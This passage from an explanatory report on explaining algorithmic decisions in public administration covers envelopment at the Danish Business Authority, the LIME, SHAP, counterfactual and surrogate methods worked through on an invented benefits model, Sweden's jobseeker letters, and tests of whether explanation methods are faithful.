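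The filter keeps out toys, but it might not stop a real document with a scribble in the signature box or a type of form missing from the training data. The researchers give no error rates for the filter or the detector, so readers can't tell how often such cases got through.

The authority dealt with another input problem in its project on identity documents. Users photographed their passports in poor light and at odd angles, and the software library the lab had imported was sensitive to the angle. Rotating the pictures before processing them made the results more reliable. A developer at the lab admitted that importing a library was "one of the risky parts", since the lab had discovered this weakness only by using the library.

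### Adjustable thresholds and small models

For some models, the lab suggests a threshold and caseworkers can raise or lower it. They can also mute a model, which switches off its recommendations. In one case, caseworkers muted a model whose output they found useless, and the lab took it down to retrain it. A team leader told the researchers that these controls had done a lot to make staff accept the technology.

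Results take more work to explain when staff can adjust the threshold. In the fictional benefits agency, 600 claims a year have only an income mismatch and score 20%. If a caseworker lowered the threshold from 30% to 18%, the agency would start checking all of them. A claimant checked in May could then have the same file as someone who wasn't checked in April, and an expert who examined the model would find that it hadn't changed. The agency can explain the different treatment only if it has recorded who changed the threshold, when and why.

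Retraining its models in batches also benefited the authority by making caseworkers and data scientists talk to each other. One caseworker recalled that many bakeries had once been committing fraud, but said it no longer made sense to look for bakeries because the same businesses were now selling flowers or making computers. Another understood the model much better after helping to train it and seeing its outputs.

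Finally, the authority prefers many small models to one large one. Each does a single job when a particular event occurs, such as a document arriving, and passes on its result. Because the parts depend little on one another, a fault in one is less likely to spread, and staff can check each result separately. To find out why a registration stalled, an investigator can follow the results from step to step, even if one step is a neural network.

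### Envelopment

Asatiani and colleagues call this way of limiting a system envelopment. The term comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. Factories mark that space with stripes on the floor and keep people out of it. A robot is safe only if it can handle every situation it meets, so engineers can either make the robot more capable or use an envelope to reduce the number of situations.

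The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the example of a dishwasher, which works inside a closed box that its designers built around a simple machine. A humanoid robot that washed dishes in an ordinary kitchen would have to recognise plates, avoid people and cope with whatever else it found there. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagined such a robot ruining a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or washing a tablet computer that it mistook for a plate.

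Floridi used the idea of envelopment to explain when robots succeed. Robbins turned it into a test of when people should accept a machine whose reasoning they can't follow. Under this test, they need to know the machine's training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries. Asatiani and colleagues treat each of these five as a kind of envelopment.

| Kind | What the organisation limits | Example from the Danish authority |
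|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The situations in which the system operates | The filter that keeps out pictures of other things |
| Training data | The cases it learns from | Labelled documents and retraining in batches |
| Input | The sources and quality of the data about a case | Rotating photographs of identity documents |
| Output | What it may produce or set in motion | Recommendations that a caseworker can reject |
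| Function | The purposes for which anyone may use it | None observed |

Function envelopment means deciding not to use a system for some purpose even though it would work. For example, an agency might refuse to use its signature detector to study people's handwriting. The researchers heard no discussion of such limits at the authority. They think this is because regulations had already fixed each system's purpose.

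An input envelope could have helped the claimant whose employer sent its payroll file a month late. The agency could program its system to compare two incomes only if both records cover the same month, and otherwise to leave the mismatch out. Her late report alone would then have scored 15%, below the threshold, and nobody would have checked her claim. The agency could apply this rule without knowing how the model works, and it would work the same way for a neural network. However, claims with real mismatches would also pass if the payroll file was late, unless the agency compared the incomes again once the right file arrived.

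An envelope can also compensate for unpredictable inputs. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can only produce legal moves, so no position on the board can make it do harm. A driverless car, however, constantly meets new situations, and its outputs can kill people. Robbins concludes that people shouldn't use a machine if they can't build a suitable envelope for it.

Dividing a system into small models complicates this test. Each of the many algorithms in a driverless car might have clear inputs and outputs, but the car as a whole may still be dangerous. Robbins therefore wants people to assess the whole machine as well as every part. The same applies to the Danish authority, because a founder experiences the registration process as a whole and may not know how many models it includes.

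Envelopes can themselves be harmful. Floridi worries that people will have to adapt to surroundings designed for machines. Something like this happened under Robodebt, when the department expected people to enter old earnings fortnight by fortnight in an online form, because the form suited the system and shifted the department's work to them.

### When an agency may use a model it cannot explain

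Asatiani and colleagues set three conditions for using a black-box model such as a deep neural network. The model's opacity must pose minimal risk to people's wellbeing. The organisation must have no legal obligation to explain the model's workings to users. It must also be able to confine the model's effects to an internal environment, with people controlling the output.

The signature detector comes close to meeting all three. A wrong rejection delays a founder, but a caseworker can correct it by looking at the page. A neural network that selected benefit claims for checking would not meet them as easily. Its selections would affect people outside the agency as soon as the agency demanded documents from them. If the checks had serious enough consequences, the GDPR could also require an explanation of how the network reached a score.

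The lab's team leader said that the authority used neural networks only "in areas with low impact or an otherwise objective relation to falseness", the latter meaning that staff could easily see whether the output was wrong. This rule was looser than the researchers' conditions because it would allow a high-impact model whose mistakes were easy to see, which their conditions would not necessarily allow.

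Robodebt would have passed a test of the model alone, because the averaging was easy to explain. But the department sent debt notices to people outside it without effective human control, which was dangerous regardless of how the system calculated the debts. Agencies should therefore apply the third condition to simple systems too.

Robbins is stricter about decisions on individuals. A person refused a loan deserves to know why, and Robbins thinks the debate has focused too much on making algorithms explainable and too little on which decisions an opaque algorithm should make at all. On this view, envelopment suits the mole scanner that helps a doctor spot cancer, but it doesn't entitle an agency to use an unexplained model to refuse someone a benefit.

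Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and alerts the operator. A false alarm may send an ambulance unnecessarily, but Robbins reasons that if the algorithm misses a real cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. This assumes that the operator stays as alert as before. An operator who has learned to rely on the alarm may take its silence as a sign that the caller is not reporting a cardiac arrest, which would leave the caller worse off.

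Agencies may also use envelopment as an excuse to avoid simpler models. Asatiani and colleagues warn against accepting a black box without seriously looking for a readable alternative. They cite Rudin's argument that many different models usually predict almost equally well on the same limited data, so there is a good chance that at least one is readable. At the Danish authority, choosing more transparent models had usually reduced performance very little. But one of its data scientists described switching to a black box if it performed much better, and only then considering how to explain it.

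### How far the Danish evidence goes

Most of the authority's measures make a system's behaviour predictable without explaining it. The filter prevents the detector from assessing toys, and muting stops bad recommendations, but neither shows why the detector misread a particular document. If the authority rejected a form that a founder had signed, a caseworker could correct the decision at once but could only guess at the cause. The correction may be enough for the founder, but the developer needs to know the cause to prevent the next mistake.

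The authority's team leader pointed out that a company dissolved by force can take the authority to court, and the authority must then document its reasons. The team leader believed the law required the authority to present only the human decision, because a person always takes part, but the authority also wanted to be able to explain the model's contribution. Looking at the page can't provide that explanation for a fraud score. The method works best for errors that are easy to see, and the decisions most likely to end in court are rarely that simple.

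Gradient boosting makes this problem more serious, because the researchers described it inconsistently in two papers. In 2020 Asatiani and colleagues presented the fraud model as the explainable one of the pair. In 2021 they wrote that boosting a decision tree makes its behaviour "far more difficult to explain". The fraud model used xgboost, the same software that Rotterdam's advisory committee considered too complex to explain to citizens.

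Both descriptions can be fair if they refer to different audiences. A data scientist at the authority wanted algorithms that could give caseworkers "some sense" of which factors mattered most. Gradient boosting can supply a list of important factors, which helps an experienced caseworker decide where to look. A company that wants to know why it received a high score needs an explanation specific to it, which a general list doesn't provide. The Danish case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the authority used explainable models wherever explanations mattered.

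Consultants outside the authority use the bankruptcy model to find companies that need help, and the authority takes no responsibility for the consequences. According to the 2021 description, the model is hard to explain, and its effects reach beyond the authority's own staff. So although its purpose is benign, it doesn't fit comfortably within the third condition.

The study doesn't measure how well any of this worked for companies. It gives no figures for wrongly rejected documents, honest founders who came under suspicion, or fraud that the models missed, and its interviewees didn't include the companies. Asatiani and colleagues call the authority a legitimate source of best practice because of Denmark's high international rankings in digital government and the lack of bad press. Neither is much evidence of how well a particular model works. Rotterdam's welfare algorithm, for example,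 was in use for years before reporters examined it.

The researchers had unusually good access and could check some of what staff told them against code and documents. But they chose the authority partly because it was committed to explainable systems, it was paying half the costs of one of the researchers, and they didn't examine long-term effects. They also recognised its practices as envelopment only after they had begun analysing the interviews. The case shows convincingly that a public body can work this way and gives useful detail about how, but it is still unknown whether doing so leads to fewer mistakes. *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, a later note by Penttinen, one of the researchers, continues to recommend the approach to public bodies. It cites the two Danish papers and a 2024 study of data security in lightweight automation systems,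 but gives no figures on outcomes.

### What developers and caseworkers must explain to each other

Every envelope depends on people who know both the work and the model, and few people do. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study of how teams in three other organisations deal with this while they are developing a system. It draws on 15 interviews with 11 people, held between 2019 and 2022. Rinta-Kahila had also worked on the Danish study.

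Two of the organisations were Australian public bodies. A state revenue office wanted to identify people likely to fall behind with their land tax, and a state hospital wanted to detect sepsis among patients waiting in its emergency department. The third, a large American company, used a model to check the safety documents of about 80,000 new contractors a year.

The study describes gaps in knowledge between the data scientist, the expert who does the work, the model, and the reality being modelled. These four form six pairs, and a project can go wrong in any of them. For instance, a tax officer may not understand the model, or the model may not match how taxpayers behave. The officer may also be wrong about taxpayers, in which case training a model to match her judgements would only reproduce her mistake.

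Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that teams narrowed the gaps in three steps. Experts and data scientists first explained their work to each other, often with help from someone who knew both fields. They then compared the model's results with the experts' beliefs, and finally changed how the organisation worked.

The tax project shows why the second step matters. The model showed that people who had once had an interest-free payment plan often became debtors later, for no obvious reason. Data scientists and tax officers looked at their histories and realised that many believed the plan was still running. Others, under 35, had not answered repeated letters, probably because the office had an old address. The office began to email them, and more paid on time. An agency that had used the model only to rank people by risk might have chased both groups as bad payers.

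At the hospital, some nurses treated a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis but disregarded a pulse of 119. The data showed that such simple limits missed cases. At the company, the specialist who had written the criteria for safety documents discovered errors in their own judgements in a blind test against an early prototype.

The hospital also learned that nurses were too busy to walk round the waiting area regularly and see whether patients had got worse. The official procedure required these checks and the developers had assumed they took place, so the team had to rethink how the system would fit into the nurses' work. No analysis of the model could have revealed this fact about its operating environment. Any agency that counts on caseworkers to catch a model's mistakes faces the same risk, and needs to find out whether they have time to open the files.

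The teams also looked for technical ways to explain their models. The tax office combined a neural network with a random forest and showed users which factors mattered most in the forest. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues regard the combination as far easier to interpret than a neural network alone. But those factors explain only the forest's output. If the neural network raised a taxpayer's score for another reason, the officer would see a clear explanation that omitted that reason.

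The evidence is thinner than for the Danish case, with fewer than four informants per organisation on average and a sepsis system that had only completed a pilot. The interviews did not include the taxpayers, patients or contractors, and nobody yet knows the long-term effects. The findings also apply mainly to organisations that can influence how developers build their systems. The tax office hired a vendor to build its model, but its staff could still meet the data scientists and correct their assumptions. An agency that buys a ready-made chatbot from a large AI company usually has no such opportunity, and may have little influence over how explainable the chatbot's behaviour is.

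## Explaining a single output after the fact

Staff at the Danish Business Authority can see whether a document lacks a signature, but they can't check a fraud score by looking at a form. If nobody can read the reasons for a score from the model itself, the agency needs a post-hoc explanation. To produce one, a specialist typically runs the model on altered versions of the case, records how the score changes and summarises the results. The agency must be able to run the model or find a vendor willing to run it, but nobody has to interpret its parameters.

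| Method | Question it answers | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which features matter most to the score in cases close to this one? | Data scientists looking for faults |
| SHAP | How much of the gap between this score and a reference score belongs to each feature? | Data scientists and auditors |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to be different for the result to change? | Affected people and their caseworkers |
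| Global surrogate | Which simple rules roughly reproduce the model's behaviour across all cases? | Managers and auditors |

All four scores of the invented benefits model are known: 5% with neither feature, 15% with late reports only, 20% with a mismatch only and 60% with both. These methods aren't needed to explain it, but it makes a good test case because readers can compare each method's answer with what the model does.

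### LIME: a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. To use LIME, a specialist takes four steps:

1. Choose the parts of the case that the explanation will mention. They can differ from the model's own features. For a claimant's letter, they could be its words.
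2. Make many copies of the case, remove some of these parts at random from each copy, and run the model on all of them.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the further the copy is from the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the model's scores, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, so that it is most accurate for the copies with the largest weights.

The numbers in the fitted formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

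L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, π stands for the weights of the copies, L measures how badly g reproduces the model's scores on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight of a copy at exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the specialist chooses. The specialist also chooses the distance measure, the number of copies and the largest number of parts that the formula may contain. With 5,000 copies, a laptop could explain one output of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds.

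The width can change the answer considerably. A benefits claim with both features has only four possible copies: the claim itself, two with one feature removed, and one with neither. Suppose the specialist makes all four equally often.

| Weight of a copy with one feature removed | Weight with both removed | Points for late reports | Points for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 30 |
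| 1/2 | 1/4 | 30 | 35 |
| 1/10 | 1/100 | 37 | 42 |

The original claim always has a weight of 1. As the width shrinks, the points approach 40 and 45, the amounts by which the score falls when the specialist removes one feature from this claim. All three rows describe the same model and claim, so an agency that reports LIME results should also record the settings.

The fitted formula is only an approximation, even for the claim it explains. With the settings in the middle row, it gives that claim a score of 57% instead of 60%, and it gives a claim with neither feature an impossible −8%. The second error matters less than the first because LIME is designed to be accurate near the case being explained.

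The method is most convincing as a way for developers to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who saw this would know that the 94% came from a quirk of the data. Rotterdam's early model benefited in a similar way from addresses that investigators had already corrected.

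### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players and the gap between the case's score and a reference score as the winnings.

The calculation starts from the reference score, adds the features of the case one at a time, and notes how far the score moves each time. Because the order can matter, it goes through every possible order. A feature's share is the average movement when that feature joins. In symbols, the share of feature i is

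φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, including the empty set. There are n features in total, and |S| is the number in S. v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

The reference for the claim that scores 60% is a claim with neither feature. The two features can be added to it in two orders, so each order counts for half.

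| Order | Late reports add | Mismatch adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports first | 10 (from 5% to 15%) | 45 (from 15% to 60%) |
| Mismatch first | 40 (from 20% to 60%) | 15 (from 5% to 20%) |
| Average | 25 | 30 |

The shares of 25 and 30 points add up to 55, the whole difference between 60% and 5%. Each share includes 15 of the 30 points that arise only when the two features occur together, because SHAP splits those points equally.

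Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions. First, the shares must add up to the gap. Second, a feature that is missing from the case must get a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its share must not fall. The first condition is useful for audit records because the figures account for the entire score, which LIME's figures don't always do.

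The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so specialists need shortcuts. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, follows much the same steps as LIME but uses weights that recover the Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates the values exactly and quickly, as *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) notes. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), a study of job advertisements that may lead to labour exploitation, used TreeSHAP for random forests and xgboost, and a version for linear models for logistic regression. It also averaged the size of each feature's shares over all test cases, which turns many local explanations into a global ranking of features.

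### What it means to leave a feature out

Most models need a value in every field, so a specialist can't leave the mismatch out and has to substitute another value. The calculation above used "no mismatch". More often, specialists substitute values from other people's files and average the resulting scores. The reference is then the average score, which is 9.1% for the fictional agency's 10,000 claims.

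The specialist can take that average in two ways. Suppose the calculation has added the late reports but not yet the mismatch. If the specialist treats the features as independent, the substitute values come from all 10,000 claims, of which 10% have a mismatch, and the score is 19.5%. If the specialist takes the substitute values only from the 1,400 claims with late reports, of which 29% have a mismatch, the score is 27.9%.

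| Reference and method | Late reports | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim with neither feature (5%) | 25.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| Average claim (9.1%), features treated as independent | 22.4 | 28.5 | 50.9 |
| Average claim (9.1%), relations between features kept | 21.4 | 29.5 | 50.9 |

These differences are small, but they can be large when features are closely related. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as shown in the last row, but offer independence as a simplifying assumption. According to the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute that develops such methods, assuming independence often produces different and misleading explanations. One reason is that the calculation can then combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 19 with 30 years of work experience.

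Keeping the relations also has a drawback, because a feature that the model ignores can receive a share. If an agency's files record seasonal work, and seasonal workers often have mismatches, the explanation could include seasonal work even though it had no effect on the score. That would be a serious error in a letter that must meet the standard of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Readers need to know which reference value the explanation starts from and which outcome the figures describe. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts need from explanations under the GDPR, showed one credit applicant in two charts. The first started at the average of 0.7 for "good credit" and ended at the applicant's 0.32. The second started at 0.3 for "bad credit" and ended at 0.68. The charts contain the same information, but every fact that lowers the score in one raises it in the other.

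### Why 30 points is not the effect of a change

A claimant who reads that the mismatch contributed 30 points might expect her score to be 30% without it. It would actually be 15%, because removing the mismatch lowers the score by 45 points. Removing only the late reports would lower it by 40 points, to 20%. The two reductions add up to 85 points, more than the whole score, because both include the extra 30 points that arise only when the mismatch and the late reports occur together.

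The confusion could lead an official to give wrong advice. If he subtracted the 25 points for late reports from 60%, he would get 35%, which is above the 30% threshold. He would then tell the claimant that the agency would have checked her claim even if she had reported on time. In fact, the claim would have scored 20% and passed.

SHAP shares also don't depend on the threshold. If the agency raised it to 65%, the claimant would not be checked, but her shares would still be 25 and 30 points. A large share also doesn't mean that a feature causes errors in claims. A late report may only be a sign of a chaotic month in which the claimant also miscounted her hours. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* accordingly treats a feature's importance as predictive rather than causal.

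### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the result. Their example is a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the bank would have lent her the money if she had earned £45,000. She can use that information without understanding the model.

Among all the changes that would lead to the desired result, the method looks for the smallest. Wachter and colleagues express this as

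min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is an altered version, f is the model and y′ is the score the person wants. The first term is large when the model's score for x′ is far from y′, and the second is large when x′ differs a lot from x. The computer searches for the best x′, raises λ to give the first term more weight, and repeats this until the score for x′ is close enough to y′. The search changes the case and keeps the model's parameters fixed, which is the reverse of training.

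The specialist has to decide what counts as a small change, since days and euros have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature k typically lies from its median. If reporting dates typically lie five days from the median and incomes €200, a change of ten days counts as 2 and a change of €200 counts as 1. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read. It doesn't work for a rare yes-or-no feature, whose median absolute deviation is zero, so the specialist has to set the cost of changing such a feature by hand.

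The benefits model has so few possible cases that no search is needed. The agency's letter to the claimant already contained the two single changes that would each bring her claim under 30%: reporting on time (20%) and matching income figures (15%).

Changing both would lower the score to 5%, but either change is enough, so the agency has no reason to mention the combination.

An experiment on law students shows how much the results depend on the distance used and the values the search allows. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With a simple distance that ignored the different scales, the search gave the students fractional and negative values for race. When the researchers allowed only the two real codes for race,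 the search returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance above, the results became readable. For example, one student would have needed an exam score of 34 to get an average predicted grade.

For the two Black students among the five examples, however, the answer was a higher exam score and being white. This showed that the model treated them differently because of their race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes one way to get a different result and there may be others.

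### Which changes an agency should suggest

An auditor needs to see the finding about race, but an agency could not send it to a claimant as advice. Before sending counterfactuals to claimants, an agency should decide which features the search may change. Age and country of birth are obvious exclusions. If the result would change only when these features are altered, the agency should investigate its model rather than tell the claimant that nothing can be done.

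Other changes are possible only for some people. More education may be realistic at 25 but not at 60, and a seasonal worker can't make her monthly pay steady. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one. A caseworker who knows the claimant could also leave out suggestions that would be pointless or insulting.

The right wording depends on what the claimant wants to do. Wachter and colleagues list three purposes: understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a better result in future. If the payroll record is wrong, the claimant can contest the mismatch now by sending a payslip. She can't undo a late report, but she can report on time next month. The sentence "your score would have been 15% if the amounts had matched" is true, but it might make a worried claimant think she should copy the payroll figure even when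 it is wrong. The agency should ask her to report what she actually earned and to dispute the record if it differs.

The method also changes one feature while holding the others constant, although in practice they often change together. Wachter and colleagues defend this for finding mistakes in a file, because an error in one field needn't affect the rest. It is a weaker basis for advice, because a jobseeker who moves to another city may also change occupation, and her score could then differ from what the letter led her to expect. The agency may also retrain the model or move the threshold before her next claim, so it should present a counterfactual as an explanation of this result, without promising the same outcome for a later claim.

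Agencies can combine the methods. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which deals with payment fraud, recommends recording SHAP values for every transaction and generating counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews, an estimated 2% to 5% of blocked payments. Counterfactuals are limited to these cases because the system has 200 milliseconds to respond and generating one takes about 100. A benefits agency that writes letters over several days could prepare a counterfactual for everyone it checks.

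### Surrogate models for the whole system

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates an opaque one. ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes it as a simpler model, often a decision tree or a list of rules, built from the opaque system's data and predictions. Specialists train it on the opaque model's outputs instead of the true outcomes because it is meant to describe that model, including its mistakes. LIME builds a surrogate for inputs similar to a single case, while a global surrogate covers all cases.

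The specialist must choose how simple to make the explanation. The rule "check claims with both late reports and a mismatch" reproduces every selection by the benefits model. The shorter rule "check claims with a mismatch" agrees with the model on 9,400 of the 10,000 claims. The other 600 all concern people with a mismatch who reported on time, and the shorter rule wrongly implies that the agency checks them. A manager might accept the shorter rule as a rough description of the system, but a caseworker shouldn't use it to explain an individual result.

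### What public bodies use

Little is publicly documented about which explanation methods government agencies use, and many agencies may not need one. In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) surveyed Dutch public service providers about automated risk selection. Of the 50 that answered, 22% used it, 68% did not and 10% didn't know. The response was low, so these percentages are only indicative. Most tools were "simple" decision trees, which seldom need a post-hoc explanation. One organisation said it was not yet experimenting with black-box AI because it would be unable to explain its decisions. According to the research centre BigInsight, the Norwegian labour and welfare agency NAV took a planned tool for predicting sick leave, and its explanations, to the data protection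 authority's testing programme.

The best-documented case is Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish Public Employment Service, which since 2020 has used a neural network to help decide which jobseekers may join a support programme called Prepare and Match. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the agency's decision letters, draws on information the agency supplied up to October 2023. The network estimates a person's chance of finding work within six months. Fixed rules then combine this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and place them in one of three groups: too near to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away.

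The letter lists four factors that "primarily" contributed, for example unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. The agency's template always puts unemployment duration first, and LIME ranks the others. LIME can produce a figure for each factor, such as +0.4% for age and −0.3% for education, but the letter gives only the names. The jobseeker can't see whether a factor helped or hurt her, or which value the agency had on file.

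The letter also presents LIME's ranking as reasons for the decision, although LIME explained only the estimated job chance. In the study's hypothetical example, a 50-year-old who has been out of work for two weeks has an estimated job chance of 40%, and the rules class him as too near to the job market. His age lowered the estimate and so counted against that result, but the letter would list age among the reasons for it. The agency would mislead him in this way even if LIME had analysed the network perfectly. The letter also omits the thresholds between the groups, which the agency adjusts partly to control how many people join.

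Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson studied the same system in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (2024) and argued that people have less reason to trust approximate explanations than a model whose logic they can read. In May 2026, Arbetsförmedlingen's web page *How we assess how quickly you can get a job* still described the tool as in use. The page doesn't name an explanation method, so the latest evidence that the agency uses LIME is from 2023.

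*Too Far Away from the Job Market* recommends dropping the list of factors from the letters. If the agency put unemployment duration into the statistical model, it could tell a jobseeker that her need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the programme takes people between 3 and 7. She could also use an online form to ask what would happen if she moved to Stockholm or took a degree. To answer, the agency would only have to rerun the network with the changed details, and she could decide which changes were realistic.

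## Checking whether an after-the-fact explanation is right

A jobseeker can change her city in an online form, rerun the network and see whether the result changes, without anyone having to interpret it. A list of contributing factors is harder to trust because two correct calculations can produce different lists.

The benefits claim that scores 60% is an example. Its SHAP shares depend on which claims the specialist chooses for comparison.

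| Comparison | Late reports | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with neither feature (5%) | 25 points | 30 points |
| Other late reporters, whose incomes match (15%) | 0 points | 45 points |
| Other people with a mismatch, who reported on time (20%) | 40 points | 0 points |

Everyone in the second row reported late, so late reporting can't account for any of the difference. All three rows are correct, but for different questions. The second explains why the agency picked this late reporter rather than another. But the agency would mislead the claimant if it told her that her late report had played no part, because her claim would have passed if she had reported on time. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two population groups, in which changing the reference dataset moves almost the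 whole attribution from one feature to the other.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what determined the output. Caseworkers who expect people who report late to make mistakes will find "late reports" a plausible reason even when the model relied on something else. Checking faithfulness means testing the explanation against the model.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

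A saliency map highlights the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network. An agency might request one to find out whether its signature detector relies on the signature. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some of these maps look right even when the network has learned nothing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests for maps that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. The first replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of the original network. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

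Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Maps from GradCAM and plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel, did change, so those two methods passed. With a fifth method, Integrated Gradients, a bird's outline was still visible after several groups of layers had been randomised, although the map no longer showed correctly which pixels counted for or against the result. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. Pen strokes have sharp edges, so a map of this kind would highlight a signature whatever the AI system had learned.

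Later studies make the test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. Newer methods can still fail it. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image network barely changed the maps from a method called SplitLRP. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that explanation quality did not reliably improve with network size.

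This problem can also affect models trained on tabular data. Bordt and colleagues trained one linear model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. The paper shows explanations for only a few patients and compares them visually, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. An agency can test for it by training a copy of its own model on random labels and comparing the two models' explanations.

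### When methods disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation methods and hope that they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. To judge whether methods agreed, the interviewees compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. Nearly all ignored differences in the numerical values, because the methods LIME and SHAP measure different things.

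The researchers turned these criteria into measures that an agency can reuse. The simplest, feature agreement, is

number of features that appear in both top-k lists / k

If two explanations share three of their top five features, their agreement score is 0.6. Stricter versions of the score count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, or the same direction of effect, in both explanations.

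Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both used the same large segments of the image.

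Another group of 25 people looked at conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They gave three main reasons: the method had better theory or a newer paper behind it (33%), the explanation matched their intuition (32%), or people normally used the method for data in tables (23%). Relying on intuition is risky in public administration, because an official who distrusts people who report late will prefer the explanation based on late reporting. Of only 14 people who were counted on how they resolve disagreements at work, 12 (86%) had no principled way to do it. Seven of them used rules of thumb and five had no answer. The other two people measured faithfulness.

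Some apparent disagreements between explanation methods come from differences in setup or from sampling error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. The specialist then compares how the methods handle missing features and which reference they use, and measures the error from using too few samples. The methods really disagree only if their setups match and sampling error doesn't account for the difference. The three rows for the benefits claim use different references, so they don't contradict one another. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to how methods replace missing features and treat interactions, and looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

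The same explanation method can give different reasons for the same prediction if the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same person. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. In one example, a person's sex was in the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. Both explanations may be faithful, because the models use different information. An agency that replaces its model may therefore have to give people new reasons for the same result. Agencies also can't explain an opaque model's prediction by pointing to a readable model that makes the same one.

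*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely related features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose an agency compares a claimant's income with both payroll and tax records, and the two mismatches nearly always occur together. Two training runs might produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the payroll mismatch and the other on the tax mismatch. A ranking of the two must then either change between the models, which makes it unstable, or stay the same and be wrong about one of them. The agency can avoid this choice by leaving the two unranked and telling the claimant "your income did not match our records", which is also easier to understand.

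### Why a large share may say nothing about a change

For the claim that scores 60%, removing the mismatch lowered the score by more than the mismatch's share. In other models, even a share that the specialist calculated carefully may not show whether a change would raise or lower the score.

Suppose a model uses only one feature, the number of days by which a report was late. SHAP then gives that feature the whole gap between the score and the reference:

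share = score − average score

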